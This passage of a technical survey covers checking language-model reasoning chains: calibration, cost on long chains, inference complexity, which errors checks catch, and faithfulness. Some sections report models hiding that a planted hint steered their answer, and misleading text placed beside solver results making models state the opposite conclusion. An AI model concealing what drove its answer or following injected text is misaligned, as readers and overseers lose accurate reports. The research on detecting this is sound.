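Probabilities that are well calibrated on one kind of problem may be poorly calibrated on another. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, the calibration error of Gemma3-4B's token probabilities after reasoning was 0.16 on photographs of pets and 0.68 on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions. The error can also change direction. Li and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities for negated statements were 0.029 too high on everyday and general texts and too low by the same amount on biomedical ones.

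A checker can lose its calibration when errors become more or less common. Suppose researchers calibrate it on chains in which 80% of the steps are right, then use it on harder problems where only 50% are. Before checking, the odds that a step is right fall from 4:1 to 1:1. If the scores for right steps and for wrong steps are each distributed as before, a score of 0.9 now corresponds to odds of 9:4 instead of 9:1, or a probability of 0.69. Researchers can correct the scores with an estimate of the new error rate. If the kinds of errors also change, they need new labelled chains to recalibrate the checker.

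### Few tests of whole chains

There is little evidence on whether logical scores for whole chains are calibrated. Studies of chain checkers mostly report accuracy, F1 or the share of chains that pass. One exception is the test of Sampled BN, whose final probabilities were less well calibrated than those from voting.

*Temporalizing Confidence (2025)* also measures calibration but uses a different kind of logic. Its formulas describe how confidence should change over a chain, for instance smoothly, and don't test whether the steps contradict or support each other. The confidence estimates it started from had calibration errors between 0.465 and 0.485 on high-school maths problems, which left plenty of room for improvement.

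Calibrated step scores don't necessarily produce a calibrated chain score. *EviGen* multiplies its step scores, and the product ranked the reference explanation above a corrupted version in 98.8% of pairs. But the median score for a correct step was 0.963, and the product of 20 such scores is 0.47. If errors tend to occur together, many more than 47% of such chains will be entirely correct. The product can therefore rank explanations of similar length very well and still be wrong as a probability. To test whether it is calibrated, researchers would have to draw a reliability curve for whole chains, which requires many more labelled chains than a curve for steps.

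### What a sampling guarantee covers

The guarantee that comes with ARES covers only sampling error. For all the scores of a chain of m steps to be within ε of what unlimited runs would give, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, You and colleagues show that it is enough to do this many runs:

ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²).

For a chain of ten steps, 1,199 runs are enough to keep the error to at most 0.05 with a probability of 95%. This holds even if the entailment model gives every step a score of 1, although the scores would then carry no information about the reasoning.

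The same mathematics can give a guarantee about truth if the samples are labelled steps instead of repeated runs. Suppose a checker has accepted many steps. Researchers choose 200 of them at random from separate, independently chosen chains, and experts find that 190 are right. Setting m to 1 in the formula gives a margin of about 0.096, so with 95% confidence, at least 85% of the accepted steps are right. This guarantee assumes that the experts' labels are correct, and it applies only to chains from the same source. Because it is an average, it can't show which accepted steps are wrong.

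## Cost on long chains

ARES's sampling improves accuracy but requires extra calls to a language model. On a long chain, two other steps also add to the running time: grounding, which copies each general rule for every object it could apply to, and inference, which computes probabilities or finds the most probable world from the full set of formulas. A checker can be impractically slow because of one of these three steps even if the others are fast.

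Chain length varies widely. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025), Gemini-2.0-FT averaged 13.75 steps when it solved hard programming tasks. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), chains that led to wrong answers to puzzles averaged 5 steps for a Llama model and 51 for a Qwen model, with a maximum of 179. Reasoning models can produce much longer chains, and according to *LCoT-GV* they sometimes repeat the same passage hundreds or thousands of times. The studies split text into steps differently, so their counts are only roughly comparable.

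### Calls to a model

The simplest design compares every pair of claims. Entailment has a direction, so the checker tests each pair both ways, which takes 100 × 99 = 9,900 calls for 100 claims. Contradiction has no direction, so a checker that looks only for contradictions needs half as many calls. Either way, doubling the length of the chain roughly quadruples the number of calls.

Checking each step against all the earlier text takes only one call per step, but each call is longer than the last. A chain of 200 steps with 50 tokens each contains 10,000 tokens, and the checks read a total of 995,000 tokens of earlier text.

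Translating steps into logic adds model calls. In VeriCoT, the method of Feng and colleagues, a step that needs no new names takes one call to translate, and each round of adding names takes two more. Proposing premises takes one call, and translating them takes one call per premise. A step with three proposed premises therefore takes at least five calls, or eight if a judge reviews each premise separately.

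Checking adds a manageable amount of time on short puzzles. Wang and colleagues, who developed SSR, measured the total running time of several methods on the same problems. Plain reasoning chains took 266 minutes, Logic-LM 362, SSR 435 and VeriCoT 452, so VeriCoT took about 70% longer than plain chains. But Wang and colleagues limited the models to 1,000 tokens of output, so these times are weak evidence of the running time on chains ten or a hundred times as long.

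In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) divide longer mathematical proofs into modules. Each module states its own premises, conclusion and proof in ordinary language, and a model checks it separately. This takes one call per module, plus others to translate the proof and combine the verdicts, whereas a simpler judge reads the whole proof in a single call. On competition problems, the modular method raised fewer false alarms than the simpler judge and found about the same share of errors.

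The length of each check did not grow with the length of the proof. Barkallah and colleagues prove that this holds in general if every module is short, relies on few others and inherits its assumptions from only a few levels above it. The initial translation still requires reading the entire proof. *StepProof* (2025) found that translating proofs into a formal language and proving them one step at a time was faster than handling each whole proof at once, partly because repeated attempts took less time.

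*HERMES* (2025), a system that checks mathematical reasoning as a model writes it, gives a formula for how such costs grow. If a model writes N tokens and makes K attempts to check each of T steps, the total is at most proportional to

N² + K·T·N².

The N² arises because the compute needed to write each token grows with the amount of text before it. The second term is a worst case in which every check is as long as the whole chain. Suppose the chain has 10,000 tokens and each of 200 checks uses 300 tokens, with one attempt per check. According to the formula, checking takes 200 times as much compute as writing the chain. Using the actual length of the checks, it takes 200 × 300² / 10,000², or 18%, as much.

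### How many samples ARES needs

You et al. prove a bound on the number of samples ARES needs. For a maximum error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.1, 265 samples per step are enough for a ten-step chain, or 2,650 in total. The number per step grows slowly with the length of the chain, and for 200 steps it is 415, or 83,000 samples in total. An exact calculation would take far more work, because scoring the last of the 200 steps would mean considering 2¹⁹⁹ selections of earlier steps.

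Accepting a larger error reduces the number of samples far more than shortening the chain does. With a maximum error of 0.4, a ten-step chain needs only 17 samples per step. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, this setting lowered ARES's macro-F1 from 0.640 to 0.595 on PRMBench and from 0.708 to 0.687 on DeltaBench. It made almost no difference on the two datasets with planted errors. A rough score is often enough because it only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

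Caching saves calls without loss of accuracy. If two runs have accepted the same earlier claims, the entailment model receives the same input, so ARES can reuse its output. This reduced calls to 3% of the bound on five-step synthetic chains and 31% on DeltaBench. If the entailment model returned only 0 or 1, and every run included all the base claims, one call per step would be enough. ARES included each base claim with a probability of 0.95 in the main tests, but including all of them gave better results in a separate test on ClaimTrees.

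Caching probably helps less on long chains with many doubtful steps. Twenty doubtful steps allow more than a million selections, so two runs will rarely match.

### Copying rules for every object

Suppose a chain puts 50 events in order, and the checker uses the rule "if x is before y and y is before z, then x is before z". Each of the three variables can stand for any of the 50 events, so the rule has 50³ = 125,000 groundings. A rule with two variables would have 2,500. Because the number of groundings multiplies with each added variable, about 35 of the science rules that Khot and colleagues extracted could produce more than a million ground formulas.

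Giving each variable a type reduces the number of groundings. If the 50 objects are 20 people, 25 days and 5 museums, a rule about a person visiting a museum on a day has 20 × 25 × 5 = 2,500 groundings instead of 125,000. This doesn't reduce accuracy if the types are right, but the translator has to assign them.

A checker can also skip any grounding whose "if" part is certainly false. In Markov logic, such a grounding is satisfied in every remaining world, so leaving it out doesn't change any probability. Skipping groundings whose "if" part is unlikely saves more computation but makes the result approximate.

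### Why inference is hard

A chain with 200 uncertain claims has 2²⁰⁰ possible worlds, or about 10⁶⁰. No program can enumerate them all, so a practical one has to exploit structure in the formulas. Dickens and colleagues note that weighted MaxSAT is NP-hard and that answering queries in many probabilistic logics amounts to weighted model counting, which is "#P-complete or worse".

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also lead to fast methods for a large family of problems, such as scheduling and route planning, for which nobody has found any. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions instead of finding one, and are generally harder.

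If the only constraints are pairwise contradictions, finding a world that satisfies all of them is trivial, because one can reject every claim. But finding the least total weight of claims to reject is NP-hard, and counting the worlds without a contradiction is #P-complete. Markov logic has the same difficulties. Koponen (2026) notes in *Domain Size Asymptotics for Markov Logic Networks* that no known algorithm can compute or closely estimate every probability in time polynomial in the number of objects and the length of the formulas.

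These results describe the worst cases, and many chains are much easier to check. Deciding whether one step follows from a few formulas is usually quick. *ReaComp* (2026), which builds solvers for puzzles, gives a time of 300 milliseconds for each call to a verifier written in the logic language Prolog. At that rate, two tests for each of 200 steps would take two minutes, but a search that tried 100,000 candidate rules would take more than eight hours.

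### What makes inference affordable

If each step depends only on the one before it, a checker can calculate exact probabilities in order, from the first step to the last. For 200 steps, this takes 199 short calculations like the one for the museum's closure, even though the chain has 2²⁰⁰ worlds.

Circuit compilation extends this idea to other formulas. A program converts the formula into an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications. *Reasoning with Probabilities* (2026) describes such circuits as the main computational model for weighted model counting. The result is exact, and if the probabilities change, the checker can put the new numbers into the same circuit. ProbLog and Copper both benefit from this.

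However, the circuit may be large. A program working along the chain must track every combination of truth values for the earlier steps that can still affect later ones. Three such steps have eight combinations, while 40 have about a trillion. The formulas that Richardson and colleagues test in ModelLog contain only two or three claims, so even listing every world is easy.

Lifted inference exploits symmetry between objects. If a chain mentions ten penguins and nothing distinguishes them, only the number that fly matters. A program can therefore group the 1,024 possible combinations into 11 cases, and for 50 penguins it needs only 51. *Reasoning with Probabilities* discusses a related way to reduce computation by merging states that behave alike.

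For rules with at most two variables, lifted methods can count worlds in time polynomial in the number of objects. Rules with three variables, such as the one about the order of events, are intractable in general. *Solving Combinatorial Counting Problems with Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (2026) cites extensions for special cases, such as objects in a linear order. Lifted methods also rely on symmetry between objects, which is rare in reasoning chains. Once a question states that Charlie was born in 2005 and that Bob is his parent, the two are no longer interchangeable.

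PSL avoids the search through worlds because its optimisation problem is convex. Dickens and colleagues formulate it as a constrained quadratic program, a standard type that solvers handle efficiently. However, a claim may end up half true. PSL also doesn't remove the work of grounding, since 125,000 ground rules still produce 125,000 terms to minimise.

Sampling works with almost any formula, but halving the error takes four times as many samples. It also often misses rare events. If a contradiction has a probability of 0.001, there is a 77% chance that 265 sampled worlds will not include it. Conditioning on the absence of conflict can waste even more samples. The program would have to discard 46% of its samples in the Tweety example, and about 95% with five independent conflicts of the same kind.

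### When more objects change what a weight means

In Markov logic, adding objects can also change the probability of a statement without any new evidence, and faster grounding doesn't prevent this. Suppose a checker gives a weight of 1 to the rule "if the guidebook is reliable, claim x is true", and has no evidence about the guidebook or any of the claims. With one claim, the probability that the guidebook is reliable is 0.41. With ten claims it is 0.02, and with 50 it is less than one in a hundred million.

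The probability that the guidebook is reliable falls with each added claim, even though nobody has found an error in it, because an unreliable guidebook satisfies the rule whether a claim is true or false. Each claim contributes a factor of e + 1 if the guidebook is reliable and 2e if it isn't, which multiplies the odds of reliability by 0.68. A weight chosen using chains of two or three claims would therefore be badly wrong for a chain of 50.

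Koponen shows that increasing a rule's weight doesn't always help. One result concerns a rule that forbids any object from being connected to several others at once. For a fixed number of objects, the probability that the rule has no exceptions approaches 1 as its weight grows. But for any fixed weight, this probability approaches 0 as the number of objects grows, because there are more opportunities for an exception.

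*Random Coloured Digraphs Defined by a Markov Logic Network* (Tousinejad and Koponen, 2026) studies formulas with one property and one relation, which describe coloured points joined by arrows. Depending on the weights, as the number of points grows, either the probability of every first-order statement approaches 0 or 1, or every probability settles but some settle between 0 and 1, or some probabilities never settle. An arbitrarily small change in the weights can switch the network from one of these behaviours to another.

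One remedy is to divide the weights by the number of objects. This keeps the probability that the guidebook is reliable between 0.37 and 0.41 for any number of claims, but it also weakens the rule. With ten claims, each claim in a reliable guidebook would be true with a probability of only 0.52, compared with 0.73 without the division. For the formulas that Tousinejad and Koponen study, dividing by the number of objects makes every statement's probability approach 0 or 1, and the weights no longer affect the limit.

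These theorems describe what happens as the number of objects grows without limit, but they don't give the number at which problems begin. Anyone using Markov logic in a checker should therefore test the weights on chains with as many objects as the checker will handle. ProbLog avoids the guidebook problem because its rules derive the claims from the guidebook, so adding claims doesn't change the guidebook's own probability unless there is evidence about those claims.

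### Following links between steps

On a long chain, checking each step only against the steps it relies on usually saves the most work. LogicTrack, Hu and colleagues' system, gets these links between steps from the model as it writes the chain. *LCoT-GV* instead uses a small entailment model to search a limited set of earlier steps, and reuses its work on repeated passages. Building the links still took up to three minutes per chain on a V100, an older graphics processor, while generating each chain took an average of about 14 processor-seconds on much faster hardware.

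Once a checker has recorded which statements depend on which, it takes little time to find those affected by a withdrawn statement. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes such a checker for conversations. In conversations of up to 2,000 turns, it found the affected statements in less than half a microsecond, while replaying the history took up to 190 microseconds. These were easy cases, since a withdrawal affected fewer than one other statement on average.

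The saving in tokens matters more. Rereading the longest history in the tests took 268,000 tokens per question. For two shorter histories, building the map saved tokens overall after about 16 questions. A checker that examines every step of a 200-step chain asks far more than 16 questions.

### A budget for 200 steps

Suppose each step has 50 tokens, and each call includes 100 tokens of instructions and produces 100 tokens of output. For simplicity, also suppose the premises in the question are certain and add no tokens.

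The first design compares every ordered pair of the 200 steps, which takes 200 × 199 = 39,800 calls. The second uses one call per step to find up to three earlier steps that the step relies on. It then runs the entailment model on each subset of these premises. Each step has at most eight subsets, so this takes at most 1,600 calls, for a total of at most 1,800. ARES can then draw any number of samples from the stored answers without further calls.

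| | All ordered pairs | Linked steps only |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 39,800 | 1,800 |
| Tokens read | 8.0 million | 1.4 million |
| Tokens written | 4.0 million | 0.2 million |
| Cost at gpt-oss-120b prices | $1.07 | $0.09 |
| Time with 20 calls at once, 2 seconds each | 66 minutes | 3 minutes |

The costs use the prices that *ReaComp* gives for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: $0.039 per million tokens read and $0.19 per million written. At 100 times the price per token, they would be about $107 and $9. Reasoning tokens count as tokens written, so a model that reasons at length before each answer would also cost much more.

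Neither design needs grounding if it treats each claim as a single proposition. The rule about the order of 50 events would add 125,000 ground formulas to either design. Inference is easy for the second design because 415 runs through 200 steps take only 83,000 random draws, which a computer can make in a fraction of a second. The first design could produce a dense network of constraints for which exact counting is impractical, although a MaxSAT solver might still find a good repair.

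Checking every pair of claims takes more calls but isn't necessarily more accurate. A chain of 200 claims has 19,900 pairs, so if the entailment model wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of them, the checker will raise about 200 false alarms. It will also miss contradictions that appear only when three claims are combined, as in the museum example. Testing every set of three would take another 1.3 million calls.

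The design with links can detect when a step needs several premises together, but it can miss a contradiction between steps that don't rely on each other. For example, step 12 might place Ana in Paris at noon, while step 180 places her in Rome at noon. Comparing each step with the five most similar earlier steps would probably catch this, since both steps mention Ana and noon. That would add about 1,000 calls, for a total of 2,800, or 7% of the number needed to compare all pairs.

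## Which errors the checks find and which they miss

A larger budget lets a checker make more comparisons, but it doesn't help with errors that the method can't detect. In the table, an exact check runs a solver on formulas, and a probabilistic check uses a score from an entailment model or from weighted claims. Every row except the one on ambiguous wording covers the case where all translations are correct.

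| Error | Exact check | Probabilistic check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | Yes | Yes | The claims can't all be true, so at least one has to go |
| Invalid inference | Yes | Usually | A solver finds a world where the premises are true and the step is false, but an entailment model may accept a step that only sounds right |
| Unsupported premise | Yes | Yes | Nothing in the sources entails it, though a checker that supplies missing premises may add it |
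| Carried-forward error | Only if unsupported steps can't serve as premises | Only if doubt about a step lowers the scores of later ones, as in ARES | The step does follow from the one before it |
| Arithmetic slip | Yes | Unreliably | A program can redo the calculation, while an entailment model only estimates whether it looks right |
| False but consistent premise | No | Only with outside evidence | Nothing in the chain or its sources conflicts with it |
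| Ambiguous wording | No | Partly | A solver tests one reading, but comparing several translations may show that the verdict depends on the reading |
| Irrelevant step | No | No | The step can be true and well supported, so the checker has to trace what the answer depends on |
| Reasoning not written down | No | No | Both checks read only the written chain |

### Right answers without a proof

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, provide detailed results for the first few rows. Their checker, MATP, takes a logic puzzle, a conclusion to judge as true or false, and a model's reasoning chain. It works in three stages:

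1. GPT-4o translates the puzzle's premises, the conclusion and all the steps into first-order logic in a single pass, which helps to keep the names consistent.
2. Vampire, a theorem prover, tests each step and its negation against the puzzle's premises. MATP labels the step true, false or unknown.
3. MATP collects the true steps, leaving out any that follow from those it already has. It then tests whether the collected steps are enough to settle the conclusion.

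The results place each chain in one of six classes:

| Class | Answer | Steps | Do the true steps prove the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | right | all true | yes |
| T2 | right | some false or unknown | yes |
| T3 | right | all true | no |
| T4 | right | some false or unknown | no |
| F1 | wrong | all true | not tested |
| F2 | wrong | some false or unknown | not tested |

One puzzle asks about the statement "Fiona is not big", but GPT-3.5 instead proves that Anne is big. Every step follows from the premises, but the answer is right only because the two statements happen to have the same truth value. A checker that tested only the steps would pass this chain, whereas MATP puts it in T3. In another chain, which MATP puts in F1, GPT-4o correctly derives that Bob is white and then gives the wrong answer.

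MATP compares each step with the puzzle's premises, not with the earlier steps that the model used. It can therefore flag an error carried forward from an earlier step, but it doesn't show where the error began. It also misses an invalid inference if the result follows from the premises for some other reason. As published, the third stage seems to accept a chain that merely states the right conclusion, because that statement is true and entails itself.

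To test the step labels, three of the researchers labelled the steps of 600 chains by hand. The table gives macro-F1 for MATP and for two language models that judged the steps directly.

| Dataset | MATP | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA-OOD | 94% | 48% | 61% |
| ProofWriter | 91% | 49% | 42% |
| FOLIO | 84% | 45% | 38% |

The language models often rejected correct steps that depended on several premises, and they confused "false" with "unknown".

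In another test, Zheng and colleagues altered correct ProntoQA-OOD chains to produce 50 examples of each class from T1 to T4. MATP correctly classified all the chains in T1 to T3 and 96% of those in T4. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 72% to 90%. The chains use very simple sentences and planted errors, so this test is about as easy as one of its kind can be.

MATP also has the right answer to each puzzle, which an ordinary checker lacks. If the prover's verdict on the conclusion disagrees with that answer, MATP translates the puzzle again, up to a limit of three attempts. It reached that limit without an acceptable translation on 32% of the FOLIO chains. In most of these cases, about 28% of all the chains, the formulas ran without errors but gave the wrong verdict on the conclusion, although some of the mismatches were due to errors in FOLIO's own labels. Without the right answers, MATP would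 have reported results from these faulty translations without any warning.

### Arithmetic and ambiguous wording

Arithmetic slips are easier to catch because a program can redo the calculation. In *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites each step as a calculation, an assumption or a deduction. A program then runs the calculations and compares the results with those in the chain. A language model checks the assumptions and deductions one at a time.

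On school maths solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical reasoning, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. How much a program can check depends heavily on the subject. The program handled 81% of the calculation checks in competition maths, but only 3% in stories about family relationships. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the program's checks with a language model's, accuracy after repairs fell from 90% to 83% in competition maths. That is a difference of only two problems out of 30, but accuracy also fell on two of the three sets of robot-planning tasks.

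VeryTrace extracts the facts and constraints from a question before the translator receives the chain, so that the translator can't leave out a constraint that the chain violates. On 150 planning tasks, this raised the success rate from 88.4% to 94.7%. On 150 of the family stories, which contain few explicit constraints, it made little difference (69.3% with it, 70.7% without).

Ambiguity is harder to detect because each reading can produce a valid formula. In one FOLIO premise, everything in a collection is "either a plant or an animal". GPT-4o translated this with an "or" that allows an item to be both, so the step "it is a plant, so it is not an animal" does not follow. The step does follow if "either … or" rules out being both. Zheng and colleagues count the translation as a mistake. Comparing several translations would reveal the ambiguity only if they included both readings.

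A checker also has to recognise different wordings of the same claim. *Neuro-Symbolic Logical Reasoning with Textual Entailment* (Sadeddine and Suchanek, 2026) combines a logical reasoner with an entailment model to do this. The combination can match "shut" with "closed", but it doesn't determine what an ambiguous sentence means.

### Irrelevant steps and coherent falsehoods

A true but irrelevant step passes every test of truth or support, and MATP allows such steps even in T1. Finding them requires knowing which steps lead to the answer. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to classify steps from their positions and the links between them, without using their text. It identified 66.5% of the redundant steps and 65.2% of the relevant ones. Most of the redundant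 steps were repetitions, since irrelevant steps made up less than 1% of the data.

The same approach identified only 7.9% of the steps that a judge model had labelled as hallucinated (incorrect or made up). A false claim can have the same links to other steps as a true one.

A false story scores well if its claims are consistent with each other. Suppose a model makes up a story that Ana took the 9:05 train to Lyon, arrived at 11 and had lunch there, and concludes that she wasn't at the museum in Paris at noon. None of these claims conflict, so the least weight that must be dropped to make them consistent is 0. A chain whose only false claim was that the museum was open would score worse, at 0.85.

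The checks can raise the probabilities of false claims that support each other. Suppose five invented claims each start with a probability of 0.6, and each entails the others. The claims must then be all true or all false. The odds that they are all true are 0.6⁵ to 0.4⁵, or 7.6 to 1, so the probability of each claim rises to 0.88. This calculation treats the five starting probabilities as independent evidence, although they may all come from the model that invented the claims.

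Testing for gaps would flag the first step of the trip example if the checker accepted only the question and its sources as premises. It would miss the error if a source contained the same falsehood, or if the checker let a language model supply missing premises and the model supplied the train journey. Asking a model whether the chain is coherent isn't a reliable substitute. Sun, Zuo and colleagues warn in *FACT-E* that models may confidently call a chain coherent even when one step doesn't imply the next.

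### Reasoning that the chain leaves out

A chain is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. An analysis of the model's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4. Redoing the calculation could show that 0.8 was wrong, but not that the model had chosen it to match the hint.

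Models also sometimes make a mistake in the chain and correct it internally without writing down the correction. A checker would be right to flag the mistaken step, even though the answer doesn't depend on it. According to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model may keep writing steps long after reaching an answer, but its written reasoning tends to be more faithful when it needs the steps to solve the problem.

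Most measurements of faithfulness use planted hints. In the version described in *CRoS* (2026), researchers choose questions that a model answers correctly and add a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain mentions the hint's influence.

In *Lie to Me* (2026), reasoning models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that had influenced them. The rate ranged from 35.5% for one kind of hint based on social pressure to 79.4% for one that involved breaking rules. These figures depend on how the chains are judged. For hints that invited the model to agree with the user, the rate was 53.9% when a Claude Sonnet model judged the chains and 97.3% when an automatic pipeline did.

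Which errors a checker can find also depends on the text it reads. After their train of thought, many reasoning models write a separate answer with a short explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined both in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. The hint appeared in the train of thought but not in the answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. A checker should therefore read the train of thought if it is available. However, the paper detected mentions of the hint by searching for keywords, and a text can mention a hint without stating that it influenced the answer.

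Tests with planted hints don't measure how often ordinary chains are unfaithful. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), experts examined over 1,000 chains from four models and labelled more than 300 as unfaithful. This suggests that unfaithful chains aren't rare, although a collection made for testing detectors may not be representative. The detectors did worse in subjects that depend heavily on factual knowledge.

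A consistency check can expose some unfaithful reasoning if it compares several chains. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites a study in which models sometimes answered "yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". The answers contradict each other even though each chain may be consistent by itself.

### Estimating what the model relied on

Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *NSF-CoT*, combine a logical check with an estimate of which facts the model used. Their method translates the facts in a question's context, and each step of the chain, into simple logical statements. It then estimates how much the model relied on each fact by considering how the step would change if the fact were different. A solver and a language model that judges entailment then test the step. Each step gets three scores:

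- *Groundedness* measures whether the full context supports the step.
- *Validity* measures whether the facts that the model relied on support it.
- *Utility* measures whether the step helps to reach the final answer.

Suppose the context includes the museum's notice, the weekday and a remark that Ana dislikes crowds, and the model writes that the museum was closed. If changing the remark affects this step but changing the notice or the weekday doesn't, the step is grounded but not valid in this sense, though an ordinary entailment test would accept it. The utility score also addresses irrelevant steps, which the other two can't detect.

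Pramanik and colleagues report that NSF-CoT did better than three other kinds of faithfulness test on three question-answering datasets (OpenBookQA, QASC and HotpotQA). Estimates of this kind can still be wrong when either of two facts is enough to support the answer. If the context states twice that the museum was closed, changing either statement alone may not change the answer, so the model may seem to have relied on neither.

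In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) apply a similar idea to the links between steps. They compare the probabilities the model assigns to a step given the question alone, the question with the earlier steps that justify it, and the question with all the earlier steps. Suppose these probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The earlier steps raise the log probability by ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.50 in total. Of this, ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41, or 27%, comes from steps that don't justify the new one. Liu, Zhang and Lei count this share as unfaithful.

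Liu and colleagues found only weak or inconsistent links between unfaithful reasoning chains and wrong answers across maths and multi-step question answering. A high rate of correct answers is therefore not evidence that the chains are faithful.

Whether a chain shows how the model reached its answer matters for some purposes and not others. If the premises are true and the steps are valid, the conclusion is true however the model arrived at it, so a reader can rely on such a chain to learn whether Ana could have visited the museum. The same reader can't rely on it to predict whether a hint will change the model's next answer, because that depends on how the model actually reaches its answers.

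### When the model misreports the solver

A language model can misreport a correct verdict to the user. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) gave five open models a verified solver result and asked them to state the conclusion. Under neutral conditions, only Llama-3.1-8B made any errors, in 4 of 240 cases. Misleading text placed beside the result or inside the formula made the models state the opposite conclusion in 61% of cases, and warning them about such text reduced this to 14%.

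Models can also disregard a result in their later reasoning. *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces* (2025) lists this among the errors that models make when they solve maths problems with software tools. A checker can avoid misreporting if a program displays the verdict directly. The language model can still explain the verdict but shouldn't be able to change it.

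### Assumptions made for the sake of argument

A checker can also flag sound reasoning as an error. In a proof by contradiction, for example, the writer deliberately supposes something false and shows that it leads to a contradiction. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used language models to label the role of each step in 1,260 chains. They found 161 instances of proof by contradiction and 2,514 in which a model tried alternatives one after another.

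MATP removes sentences with expressions such as "possible" or "contradict" before it checks a chain. In a proof by contradiction, this could remove the sentence that rejects the supposition but keep the supposition, which MATP would then probably label false.

A better solution is to record which suppositions each step depends on:

| Step | Relies on | Open supposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The museum is closed on Mondays | the notice | none |
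| 2. The 3rd was a Monday | the question | none |
| 3. Suppose the museum was open on the 3rd | nothing | step 3 |
| 4. Then the 3rd was not a Monday | steps 1 and 3 | step 3 |
| 5. This contradicts step 2 | steps 2 and 4 | step 3 |
| 6. So the museum was closed on the 3rd | steps 3 to 5 | none |

The checker doesn't require evidence for step 3 or add the step to the accepted premises. Each later step inherits the open suppositions of the steps it relies on. A contradiction counts as an error only if it doesn't depend on an open supposition. If it does depend on one, the chain may conclude that the supposition is false, as in step 6, which closes the supposition. If the final answer still depends on an open supposition, the checker should flag it.

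*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses a proof checker that supports this kind of argument. Recognising suppositions in ordinary prose is harder for a chain checker, because a writer may introduce one with "say" or "if so" and never formally close it.

Explosion is also a risk here. Steps 1, 2 and 3 contradict each other, so a checker that tested step 4 against all three would also have to accept "Then Ana is an astronaut". The checker should therefore test each new step only against the earlier steps it relies on, which for step 4 are steps 1 and 3. The checker for mathematical proofs in *ProofGap* (2026) similarly lets a model select the assumptions that a step may use.

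A checker that uses probabilities should treat a supposition as certain while it is open and ignore it once it is closed. If the notice has a probability of 0.9 and the weekday 0.95, and they are independent, step 6 should score at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The contradiction in step 5 is part of the proof, so it shouldn't lower this score.

Reasoning by cases works in much the same way. If the 3rd was either a Monday or a Tuesday, and the museum is closed on both days, each supposition leads to the conclusion that the museum was closed on the 3rd. The conclusion depends on neither supposition, but the checker has to confirm that the alternatives cover every possibility.

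### Retracted guesses and exceptions

Reasoning models often revise earlier claims as they write. Lee and colleagues found that the models checked a recent step an average of 19.1 times per chain. If a chain states that the 3rd was a Tuesday and then corrects this to Monday, a simple checker would report a contradiction. A better checker would withdraw the first claim, along with any step that depends on it, and test what remains.

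A retraction doesn't prove that the original claim was wrong. When models explicitly corrected a step, a judge model rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the corrections as logically correct. The checker should therefore remove a retracted claim from the accepted premises without adding its negation, and test the correction like any other step.

Many errors in these chains never affect the answer. In the reasoning models' chains, 79.6% of the faulty steps had no link to the final answer, 6.0% led to a right answer and 14.4% led to a wrong one. A checker that rejected every chain with a faulty step would discard many good answers. The 79.6% figure may be too high, because the language model that mapped the links missed some of them, and a missing link can make an error look harmless.

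Exceptions to general rules cause another kind of false alarm. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) describes a formal language for scientific arguments that separates strict steps from defeasible ones, which hold unless something counts against them. "The museum is closed on Mondays, so it was closed on the 3rd" is a defeasible step, because a notice of a special holiday opening can overturn its conclusion without contradicting the general rule. But a person's age can never exceed the current year minus the birth year, so a claim that conflicts with this rule is an error.

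The checker should mark each rule as strict or defeasible when it translates the sources, before it reads the chain. It should also require evidence for any exception. Otherwise, a model could excuse any contradiction of a defeasible rule by asserting an exception, such as that the museum had opened specially that day.

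## Comparison with voting, trained verifiers and consistency training

Voting, trained verifiers and consistency training can make a model's reasoning more reliable without translating its steps into logic. Self-consistency, a voting method, samples several chains for one question and takes the most common answer. It requires no training. A trained verifier is a separate model that learns from labelled examples to score steps or answers. Consistency training trains the language model itself to make fewer contradictory or unsupported claims.

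### Voting on the answer

Self-consistency samples several chains and picks the most common final answer. Despite its name, it doesn't test whether the claims in a chain are consistent, so a chain that contradicts itself gets the same vote as one that doesn't. The method assumes that the model reaches the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, and that its chains don't all make the same mistake.

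Suppose each chain has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and the errors are independent. The majority of five chains is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68.

If each chain is correct 60% of the time and the chains err independently, a majority of 25 chains will be correct about 85% of the time. But if the chains all misread the same questions in the same way, they are all correct or all wrong on each question, and voting leaves the accuracy at 60% however many chains are sampled.

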